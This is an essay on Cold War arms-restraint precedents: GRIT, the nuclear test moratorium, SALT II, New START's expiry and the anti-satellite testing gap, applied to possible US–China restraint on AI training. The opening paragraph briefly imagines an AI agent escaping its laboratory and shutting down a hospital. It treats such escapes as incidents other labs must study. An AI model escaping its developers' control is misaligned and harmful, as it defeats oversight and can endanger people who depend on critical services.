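The two governments might learn something from smaller incidents in the meantime, but July's break-in at Hugging Face did not require either to respond to the other. An agent that shut down a hospital in Shanghai would test them as nothing has so far. Beijing and Washington might then want to handle the matter quietly, as Washington and Moscow did in Korea in 1951. That would be harder now, because private companies run the systems involved and often publish what went wrong. Secrecy would also do more damage than it did then, because other laboratories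 need to know how an agent escaped to stop their own from escaping.

Gaddis also worried that a great power is most dangerous when it first sees itself declining, because it may turn erratic or desperate long before it is weak. The Soviet Union declined more peacefully than he had reason to expect. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the empire in eastern Europe, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and urged Ukrainians not to break away from Moscow. Gaddis had written that stability might require great powers to see a stake in their rivals' success. A government that believed it was permanently losing the AI race would be in the position of the declining power he described.

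The tolerance of spy satellites is the most useful precedent because the two sides reached it without coming close to war. Moscow found that it could not stop American satellites from taking pictures, built its own, and let its demand for a ban lapse within about two years.

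## Unilateral steps that the other side matched

The United States and the Soviet Union drifted into tolerating each other's spy satellites, but a government can also start restraint on purpose. In a reciprocated unilateral step, it stops or cuts something, tells its rival what it hopes for in return, and continues only if the rival reciprocates. The first side states its terms, so this is more explicit than most tacit bargains, but neither side signs anything and either can stop.

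A country that takes the first step may get nothing in return. In March 1957 a Japanese visitor suggested to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union suspend nuclear tests for a year. According to The Press' *Russian Plans* (1957), Khrushchev replied that stopping alone would slow Soviet progress and look weak. But a year later he suspended Soviet tests unilaterally.

### Osgood's scheme

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, tried to make going first less risky. His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, proposed a series of small steps that he called "an arms race in reverse", or GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine sympathetic to the idea, quotes his six rules, which are summarized below.

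1. Take larger risks only as the rival answers the earlier steps.
2. Vary the steps, so that they include science, trade and law as well as weapons.
3. Do not let the rival predict the next step before you announce it.
4. Mean it, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you don't.
5. Announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a stated policy, and invite the rival to respond.
6. Keep going for a considerable time, even if no answer comes at once.

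The last rule separates GRIT from tit-for-tat, in which the first side would stop after one unanswered step. Osgood expected a suspicious rival to dismiss a single gesture as a trick, so he wanted the first side to persist while keeping the stakes low. By 1980 he had ten criteria, and he put much more weight on protecting the first side if the other defected, according to Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation.

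Admirers of GRIT point to June 1963, when Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two countries agreed on a hotline. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no further steps. The thaw faded that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought the approach had worked too well, since Moscow began to propose steps of its own and Washington feared losing control of the process.

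There are two more serious objections. First, Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's point that a rival who answers small steps may still cheat when higher stakes make cheating more tempting. Second, GRIT is meant to overcome mistrust, so it cannot help with a rival in Deadlock. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) places the United States in Deadlock during the 1955 disarmament talks, which failed although the two sides were close on the main terms of a treaty.

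### Adelman's case for doing without treaties

Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan, made a similar proposal from a hawkish position. Since strategic arms talks began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed three agreements, while American missile warheads had doubled and Soviet ones had quadrupled. In *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1984, he suggested that each side consult the other and then adopt its own measures as national policy, without signing anything. This would avoid endless disputes over which weapons to include and how to verify them, and either side could adjust its policy when circumstances changed.

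He also thought negotiations could preserve bad weapons, because governments held on to obsolete ones as bargaining chips. NATO had decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons, and he doubted it would have done so if the decision had depended on a treaty.

Adelman names no Soviet step taken in response, which weakens that example. In the same article he ridiculed calls for the United States to halt new weapons unilaterally, comparing them to a union scrapping its strike fund before wage talks. So the things he wanted to give up without a treaty were mostly ones the United States no longer needed.

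His better examples are the American renunciations of nuclear weapons in space in 1962, followed by a treaty in 1967, and of biological weapons in 1969, followed by a treaty in 1972. The second also shows the danger of such steps, because Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

### The pause in nuclear testing, 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests, but that it would consider itself free to resume if the other nuclear powers refused to stop (Papers Past, *End of Nuclear Tests*). It gave up very little by stopping then. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished a test series "of unprecedented intensity", while the American series was about to begin. The United States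 went ahead with its series, and by late September the Soviet Union was testing again.

The announcement still put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then renew the pause one year at a time if inspections were working and other arms control was making progress (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*).

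The talks opened on 31 October. Both sides had hurried to test before that date, and the United States stopped with its series unfinished. The Soviet Union tested for a few more days. On 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests released him from his offer but that he would continue the pause for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. Eisenhower's decision to continue the pause is the kind of forgiveness that keeps one apparent breach from ending a bargain.

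The New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 Moscow promised not to test unless the Western powers did. Washington's commitment had weakened by 29 December 1959, when Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire in two days. He considered the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and he said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue (Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). The next day an American official, Bankhardt (1959), was drafting answers to questions about how ready the country was to test again.

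For the next 20 months the United States still did not test, although it had promised only to give notice before doing so. Its formal pledges had covered 14 months.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 nuclear tests in two months. One was the largest nuclear explosion ever, which the Americans put at 58 megatons. Khrushchev had announced shortly beforehand that testing would resume. He blamed Western threats of war over his plan for a German peace treaty, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. If that was his real reason, the pause in testing ended because of a dispute unrelated to testing.

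President Kennedy explained the damage in a March 1962 broadcast, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He was defending his decision to resume atmospheric tests and had reason to stress Soviet bad faith, but his details are useful.

- The Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months.
- Fourteen of its tests had yields of about a megaton or more, which brought its total in that class to 30. The United States had conducted 20.
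- The United States began underground tests within weeks, but could not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption.
- It could not simply have stayed ready. Top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not wait on stand-by for another country to break its word.

The pause had become a greater obstacle to weapons development as it went on. Just after a large test series, both sides had plenty of results to study. Kennedy said that by 1962 American scientists had analysed and re-analysed the data from 1958 and could learn no more from it. TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* had already reported a delay to the smaller warhead for the second version of the Minuteman missile.

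Each side could partly check whether the other was keeping the bargain. The Americans detected the Soviet tests of November 1958 within days. Underground tests were harder to detect, and the experts had judged the proposed monitoring system largely from a single underground shot, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. But the Soviet Union only had to hide its preparations for testing, which the pause did not forbid.

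Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a tacit bargain. Both sides wanted to test, both gave something up, and each said that its restraint depended on the other's. Kennedy concluded that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He did postpone underground tests in January 1963, during treaty talks, but kept the test programme ready to restart at any time (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

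### The cuts in bomb material, 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson announced that the United States would cut its output of enriched uranium by 25 per cent and close four reactors that made plutonium. He challenged the Soviet Union to follow, Smith (1964) reported in *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output*. The Soviet Union took three months to answer. Johnson had suggested that the United States might accept inspection of closed plants. Khrushchev ignored this in his reply of early March, and the Soviet ambassador remarked that the policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

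On 20 April both leaders made announcements. Johnson ordered a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years, which brought the total reductions to 40 per cent for uranium and 20 per cent for plutonium (State Department's *Editorial Note*). The plutonium total came entirely from earlier cuts.

Khrushchev's commitments were much vaguer. He had told Johnson in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that he would stop building two large plutonium reactors. This cancelled a planned increase in plutonium production but did not reduce the output of existing reactors. He gave no figure for uranium, since he wanted to base the Soviet cut on NATO's total production and did not know what France intended. He described the exercise as useful but limited, and "not a disarmament measure".

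The United States closed the reactors and, in 1964, stopped enriching uranium for weapons. Nobody outside the Soviet government knew whether, or how far, Soviet output fell, and the Soviet Union kept enriching uranium for weapons until the late 1980s.

The Soviet response may have made Johnson's announcement more attractive, but the United States would almost certainly have cut production anyway. It already had more material than it needed, and Johnson told Congress in January that the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs even without an agreement. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended the further cut in a letter of 13 February, before Khrushchev had promised anything. Presidents since Eisenhower have tried and failed to get a treaty ending production for weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010).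 Parallel announcements were far easier because they required much less of each side.

China's government saw it differently. It said that the United States had taken the Soviet Union in.

### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest exchange of unilateral steps began on 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance missile warheads. He also ordered tactical nuclear weapons removed from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, which withdrew about 500 more. Bush asked Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

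Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, its nuclear mines and the warheads of its tactical missiles, and take tactical weapons off its ships and multipurpose submarines. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises for Russia in January 1992.

The two governments did not agree on inspections or exchange figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000 tactical weapons. Other governments could see that Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992, but they could not check how many it then destroyed. In the 2000s American officials complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

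Bidgood counts Bush's approach as GRIT, and it drew a quick and very large Soviet response. But neither side gave up much. After German reunification, short-range nuclear shells in Germany would have landed on Germans or on countries that had just left the Soviet bloc. Moscow urgently needed to bring its warheads home before the republics that held them became independent. Perkovich's *No Losers* attributes the only deep cuts in nuclear forces the world has seen to the Soviet collapse. Gorbachev might well have withdrawn many of these weapons without Bush's speech, though perhaps not so fast. The American step probably made it easier for him to overrule his generals.

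### Size, order and exit

In both of the cases that went smoothly, the first side gave up something it no longer wanted. Small or surplus steps are a sensible way to begin, as Osgood thought, but a matching step shows mainly that the rival also had something to spare. It is weak evidence that either side would give up a capability it valued. A Chinese promise not to train a type of model that no Chinese laboratory planned to build would be equally weak evidence.

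The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in March 1958 failed because it came after the Soviet tests and before the American ones. A government that finished a large training run and then proposed a pause would meet the same suspicion. Fixing a date in advance, as the two sides did for 31 October 1958, avoids that problem but encourages both to hurry to finish their tests or training runs before the date.

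Osgood wanted public announcements, which put pressure on the rival. Perkovich suggests that rivals could first arrange matching steps in secret, or just signal them. For example, China might announce a moratorium on making bomb material at about the time the United States declared it had no plans to put land-based, intermediate-range missiles in East Asia. Leaders could then defend a concession at home by pointing to what they had received for it. Arranging or signaling the steps first seems better for Washington and Beijing, where any step that looked one-sided would be hard to defend.

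The end of an informal pause is the hardest part to design. The pause stops an activity but does not stop either side from preparing to resume it by surprise. Eisenhower's promise to give notice before resuming nuclear tests did not solve this, because a government can prepare for a year and give notice on the last day. Notice protects the other side only if the notice period is longer than the time that side needs to restart, which for American atmospheric tests was nearly eight months. His original offer of August 1958 was better designed, with a fixed term and a check before each renewal, but the two sides never agreed on the inspections it required.

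A pause in large AI training runs would have the same gap. Each side could go on buying chips, building data centres, collecting data and running small experiments, all of which are ordinary business. Kennedy's problem of idle scientists would be milder, since AI laboratories would still have products to maintain and could restart quickly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their pauses in 2026. But restarting quickly would help the side planning a surprise as much as the side caught out by it.

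## Keeping to an unratified treaty, SALT II from 1979 to 1986

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the terms of SALT II, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, in detail. They never ratified it, but they kept to most of its terms for about seven years. The pauses and cuts in the previous section were instead based on announcements that each government worded for itself.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It covered the land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers with which each country could strike the other's homeland. Negotiators worried most about the many missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, sets nested main ceilings, so a weapon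 counted under a narrower limit also counts under the broader ones.

| What counted | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles, on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles on land | 820 |

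Each side could also test and deploy only one new type of land-based missile, with at most ten warheads. The treaty would have run until the end of 1985.

### Why the Senate never voted

The Senate's Armed Services Committee and other critics thought the treaty unequal and, in important places, impossible to verify. It let Moscow keep all its heavy missiles, which had no American equivalent, and it limited launchers but not the total number of warheads. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate in January to put off the vote. Ronald Reagan later said the treaty had been heading for defeat anyway, but he had always opposed it, and the Senate never voted, so his claim was never tested. The Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty either.

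Carter said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan kept the policy. In 1982, on the eve of new arms talks, he promised not to undercut SALT II or the expired SALT I agreement on offensive weapons as long as Moscow showed equal restraint, though he still thought both agreements were flawed.

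### The submarine and the bomber

For three years the pledge required little of the United States. In 1985 the country approached the ceiling of 1,200 multi-warhead missiles. It had 550 on land, 31 older submarines carrying 16 each, and six new Trident submarines carrying 24 each. A seventh Trident would have brought the total to 1,214, so that September the Navy took an older submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, out of service for dismantling, which left the count at 1,198.

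Reagan described keeping to the unratified treaty as going "the extra mile". In his statement of 10 June 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), he offered Moscow an "interim framework of truly mutual restraint" but refused a double standard under which only the United States complied. The Soviet government accused Washington of "crawling" out of the treaty gradually instead of renouncing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

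In spring 1986 the eighth Trident submarine again raised the question of whether to keep to the treaty's limits. According to an internal record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Reagan tentatively decided to dismantle two more submarines immediately and to give notice that the United States would pass the ceiling of 1,320 in November. According to the same record, neither George Shultz, the secretary of state, nor Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, would be happy with this. Reagan announced the decision on 27 May, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986), saying that American forces would in future depend on the Soviet threat and not on "standards contained in the SALT structure".

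Reagan said that the two submarines' reactor cores were exhausted, that the Navy had long planned to retire them, and that he would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. The United States therefore stayed within the treaty that summer partly by coincidence. Retiring the submarines left it with 1,190 launchers for multi-warhead missiles, so the treaty allowed it exactly 130 bombers with cruise missiles. On 28 November 1986 the Air Force exceeded that limit by putting the 131st into service.

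The breach came six months after the announcement, the same notice that SALT II required for withdrawal. Khrushchev had given hardly any warning before he resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Reagan, by contrast, named the limit he would break, the weapon he would use and the approximate date, and said he would take account of any Soviet change of course in the meantime. A week after the breach, Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being.

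### What each side called a violation

Reagan's government had sent Congress three detailed reports on Soviet compliance by December 1985. Two of its charges concerned SALT II directly.

The first was the SS-25, a mobile land-based missile. The Soviet Union had already declared another missile, the SS-24, as its one permitted new type, so Washington called the SS-25 an illegal second one. Moscow replied that it was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, and the treaty did permit modernisation. An agreed statement attached to the treaty said that a missile was new if its size, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) differed from the old one's by more than 5 per cent. Washington was probably right, but the negotiators had not settled the baseline for the 5 per cent rule, so the argument was partly about how much the SS-13 had been able to carry.

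The second charge concerned telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back during a test flight. Analysts on the other side could use it to work out the missile's weight and number of warheads. The treaty allowed a state to encode the data unless this impeded verification. The Soviet Union encoded a great deal of it, and Soviet officials said the hidden data had nothing to do with the treaty and asked which data the Americans needed. Washington would not answer, because a list would have revealed what its listening posts could pick up. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter reminds Reagan that the Soviet Union had generally failed to allay American concerns. In the covering note to the directive on restraint, he said the passage on encryption "should be kept out of the public record".

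Reagan also cited a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the separate treaty on missile defences, as the Soviet government admitted in 1989. Conservatives outside the administration charged that the Soviet Union had also exceeded SALT II's overall ceiling of 2,250, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* put the excess at 250 or more. But the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle weapons to meet that ceiling by the end of 1981, and it never did because the treaty never entered into force.

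Even Reagan, the Soviet Union's chief accuser, indicated that it had kept to the limits that were easiest to count. He complained that it had built up "to within a few launchers" of the ceilings of 820 and 1,200, which implies that it had not exceeded them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is too generous in saying that both states honoured the terms until 1986.

The United States had also expanded its conditions for keeping to the treaty. In 1982 Reagan asked for equal restraint. By June 1985, according to Poindexter's summary, he wanted Moscow to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva. The treaty permitted much of that build-up, so Moscow could have complied fully with SALT II and still not met Reagan's conditions. This weakened its incentive to correct the violations.

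### Why it lasted as long as it did

When Carter and Brezhnev said they would comply with SALT II, both knew what the limits were, as did Reagan later. Negotiators had spent more than six years on the numbers, and the two governments had exchanged an agreed list of the weapons each possessed at signature.

The counting rules were just as important, and a purely tacit bargain could hardly have produced them. Satellites could not show whether a particular missile held one warhead or ten, so SALT II counted every launcher of a type developed and tested for multi-warhead missiles as a multi-warhead launcher, whatever it held. A submarine's launchers counted from its sea trials, and a bomber's conversion counted when the aircraft left the workshop. Weapons in storage or under repair also counted. Each rule tied the limit to something a satellite could photograph, and the two sides promised not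 to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification.

Both sides could also take complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dated from 1972 and did not depend on SALT II being ratified. It could discuss ambiguous cases and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, but it could not rule on disputes, and it did not resolve the one over the SS-25. Washington still wanted to use it after Reagan's decision. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* (Djerejian, 1986) offered a special session from about 22 July at which Americans would answer Soviet questions about the new policy and raise their own complaints.

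SALT II was thus an informal understanding, written out in unusual detail. Its lack of legal force seems to have mattered less than the drafting. Washington and Beijing have no comparable text for AI, and they have not agreed on a list of who has which chips or on a definition of a training run. A text that spelled these out could be useful even if neither government ratified it.

### Whether the limits asked for much

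George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one. High compliance with shallow agreements is little evidence that states would keep deep ones, which give them more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. By this argument, seven years of compliance with SALT II would not by itself show that the treaty changed what either side did.

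Reagan's 1986 statement gives enough figures to test this on SALT II. The American figures for 1986 follow from the submarine counts above.

| Launchers for multi-warhead missiles | Ceiling | US, 1979 | US, 1986 | Soviet Union, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On land | 820 | 550 | 550 | about 600 | just under 820 |
| On land and at sea | 1,200 | about 1,050 | 1,190 | about 750 | just under 1,200 |

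The ceiling of 820 did not constrain the United States, which had planned to stop at 550. The ceiling of 1,200 did not constrain it until 1985, when it had to give up one ageing submarine to stay within the limit. About fourteen months later, the United States had left the arrangement. On the American side, the objection looks close to right.

It is harder to tell whether the ceilings restrained the Soviet Union. Moscow added some 450 multi-warhead launchers in seven years and stopped just short of both ceilings. That is consistent with the ceilings holding it back, but Soviet negotiators had presumably agreed to numbers that suited their own programme, and if so, Moscow would have stopped there anyway. Warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles meanwhile rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000.

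The overall ceiling is the best evidence for Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. The list exchanged in 1979 showed 2,504 Soviet launchers and bombers, so the ceiling of 2,250 would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250. It did not make this reduction, which was the clearest real cut in the treaty.

Two other limits were probably more restrictive. American analysts believed that the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry far more than the ten warheads the treaty allowed, and the Soviet Union kept to ten. The treaty also allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile, and each wanted two. The Soviet Union built the SS-25 as its second. Reagan denounced it, and in the same statement asked the Pentagon for options on a small missile that would have been a second new American type alongside the Peacekeeper. The most bitter dispute probably arose over this limit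 because both sides wanted to escape it.

No large buildup followed the end of the arrangement. Reagan said in May 1986 that he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons, and that the United States would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. This too suggests the ceilings had not been holding back much. The ceilings still made each side's forces more predictable, as satellite photographs had.

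Slack under an AI limit could run out much faster than it did under SALT II. In 1979 the ceiling of 1,200 was about 14 per cent above the American total, and that slack lasted six years. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan's model of a pause assumes, a ceiling 14 per cent above current use would be reached in about five weeks. The shallow limit would then have to become a deep one or be renegotiated. Washington and Beijing could choose a much higher ceiling, but it would restrain neither country until it was reached.

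### New START after February 2026

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Over the treaty's lifetime, the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

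Much of that verification had stopped before the treaty ended. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia halted the data exchanges but promised to respect the caps. For three years, both sides said they were keeping to the caps but lacked most of the means of checking.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Reuters' *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) says that Donald Trump declined, while *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, an Associated Press report in The Independent, says that Washington had not responded. Both may be true, since Trump seems to have sent no formal reply but posted on the day of expiry that American experts should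 work on a new treaty "rather than extend" a badly negotiated one that Russia was violating. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, also said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" while China built weapons without constraint, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

Moscow sent mixed signals too. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reported that hours before the treaty expired, Moscow said both sides were free to choose their next steps. Axios then reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". Five days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced something very similar to an informal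 extension. He said Russia's moratorium would last "only as long as the United States doesn't exceed the said limits", and that he had reason to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them.

This arrangement is weaker than the one under SALT II, when Carter, Reagan and Brezhnev all made conditional promises in public. In 2026 only Russia has done so. The American government remains free to exceed 1,550 warheads, so if it stays under that number, nobody can tell whether it is reciprocating or just hasn't added more yet. Russia's motives are also uncertain. Reuters cites analysts who think Moscow wants to avoid the cost of an arms race while it pays for the war in Ukraine.

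The limit is also harder to monitor. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but New START counted the warheads on each missile, which required inspectors. It also counted each bomber as a single warhead, whatever the aircraft could carry. Expert estimates that each side deploys about 1,700 warheads, reported by Fox News, therefore don't mean that either has broken the cap. Judging compliance now requires applying the expired treaty's counting rules to figures that neither government supplies.

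Little has happened since to settle the matter. On 3 March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with more than one re-entry vehicle, the casing that holds a warhead on its way down, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test broke no limit but showed one way the United States could add warheads quickly. Six months after expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, described a one-sided moratorium and no dialogue between the two countries. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, knew of no American breach but saw preparations to expand.

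Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they set no timetable for it and announced no plan for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that morning that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That is about half the American stockpile and a far larger cut than SALT II required of either side. Trump said it would be "a hard thing for me to do".

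## Restraint in testing anti-satellite weapons

No treaty has ever prohibited a state from destroying its own satellite, yet no government shot one down between September 1985 and January 2007. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, has called this an "unofficial moratorium". It is harder to say how much of it was due to restraint.

### How the weapons work

The Secure World Foundation (2013), a nonprofit that studies space security, distinguishes two main kinds of anti-satellite weapons that travel into space by whether the interceptor enters orbit.

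A direct-ascent weapon uses a missile, launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft, to release an interceptor on a path that crosses the satellite's. Modern interceptors carry sensors, steer themselves into the target and need no explosive. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, hitting a satellite can be easier than stopping a missile, because a satellite follows a predictable path and usually carries no decoys. A missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres over the ground can typically lift it to a height of about 1,000 kilometres. A country with good missile defences therefore already has most of what it needs for an anti-satellite weapon.

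A co-orbital weapon goes into orbit and then manoeuvres towards its target, either at once or after lying dormant. The Soviet version, *Istrebitel Sputnikov* or "satellite fighter", flew close to the target and exploded, with shrapnel effective to about 50 metres. Other designs could ram a satellite, damage it with a robotic arm or jam it at close range.

A destructive test is very hard to hide because the US military tracks objects in orbit larger than about 10 centimetres and publishes a catalogue of them. After China destroyed a weather satellite in January 2007, a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on weapons policy, found 40 new pieces of debris in the catalogue and expected more. According to Weeden's *2007 Chinese Anti-Satellite Test Fact Sheet* (2012), the interceptor and the satellite met at more than 32,400 kilometres an hour. At that speed solid objects behave like liquids,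 so the two passed through each other. The fragments kept largely to their original paths, in two clouds that began to spread around the orbit within minutes.

Debris in a very low orbit soon falls back into the atmosphere, while debris several hundred kilometres higher can stay up for decades. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces from all anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. This debris threatens every country's satellites, including the tester's own. But the tester gets all the military benefit and bears only part of the damage, so the debris gives it less reason to stop than it gives other countries to object.

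### Soviet tests and the American reply

*Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (Secure World Foundation, 2024) lists about 20 interceptors that the Soviet Union launched at its own target satellites between October 1968 and June 1982. The programme left nearly 900 pieces of debris, 252 of them from the first pair of attacks.

The Soviet Union paused its anti-satellite tests after December 1971. The list dates the next test attack to 1973, but the satellites' serial numbers fit early 1976, so the pause probably lasted about four years. During the pause, the superpowers signed their first strategic arms treaties and promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. The Soviet government may have been holding back on purpose, but the test record alone isn't enough to establish that.

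The United States had tested in a way that made less debris. From the 1960s it kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Their 1.4-megaton warheads would probably have destroyed a satellite up to eight kilometres away. According to the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), the United States tested the system about ten times by flying missiles past old rocket bodies and other debris without destroying them, partly to avoid making more debris. It formally ended the programme in 1975.

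Soviet testing then helped bring the United States back to developing anti-satellite weapons. Declassified White House papers from the 1970s, discussed in The Space Review, show that officials were concerned about an emerging Soviet threat and thought it required an American weapon. According to the Secure World Foundation (2023), the United States also worried that Soviet satellites could track its ships and guide attacks on them. In response, it developed a missile that an F-15 fighter launched during a steep climb. Between 1977 and 1979, the two governments held talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons but reached no agreement.

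In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, announced that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet Union had spent 14 years testing its weapon and the American missile had not yet flown, so the United States had much the same reason to be suspicious of the timing as when Khrushchev stopped nuclear tests in March 1958.

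The United States went ahead with a test on 13 September 1985, when a missile launched from an F-15 destroyed Solwind P78-1, an American scientific satellite. The last of the debris stayed in orbit for almost 19 years. The Soviet Union did not respond with a test of its own.

Later that year Congress barred tests against objects in space as long as Moscow also refrained from them, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. Ronald Reagan threatened in 1986 to veto a bill that kept the ban. The Air Force could still fire the missile at empty space, and did that year, but it never hit another satellite. In 1988 the administration cancelled the programme after cost overruns, delays and technical problems.

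### Why the gap lasted

Both superpowers depended on satellites to watch each other and to warn of an attack, and each had long tolerated the other's. That explains well why neither attacked the other's satellites. It doesn't explain why tests stopped in the 1980s, because the Soviet Union relied on satellites throughout the 1970s and still tested anti-satellite weapons. Valuing satellites also didn't stop governments from building weapons against them. The Aerospace Corporation (2020) notes that some American administrations treated space as a sanctuary from war while developing anti-satellite weapons.

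Concern about debris is a weaker explanation for the restraint of these years. The Soviet Union tolerated hundreds of fragments from its own tests, as the United States did the debris from Solwind. The United States had tried to avoid creating debris in the 1960s, but there is little sign that either government stopped testing in the 1980s because of it.

The quality of the weapons probably mattered more. The Soviet Union launched four interceptors at targets from 1980 to 1982. The first three failed, and the fourth may have worked. The American missile had hit its target but was late and over budget. Still, Moscow maintained the old system's targeting and control equipment, and in November 1990 and December 1991 it flew the rocket for a more capable successor, Naryad. A Russian rocket launched in December 1994 may have carried a Naryad interceptor as a hidden second payload, and something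 from that launch broke into 27 catalogued pieces. Weapons development therefore continued during the "moratorium", and only the shooting down of satellites stopped.

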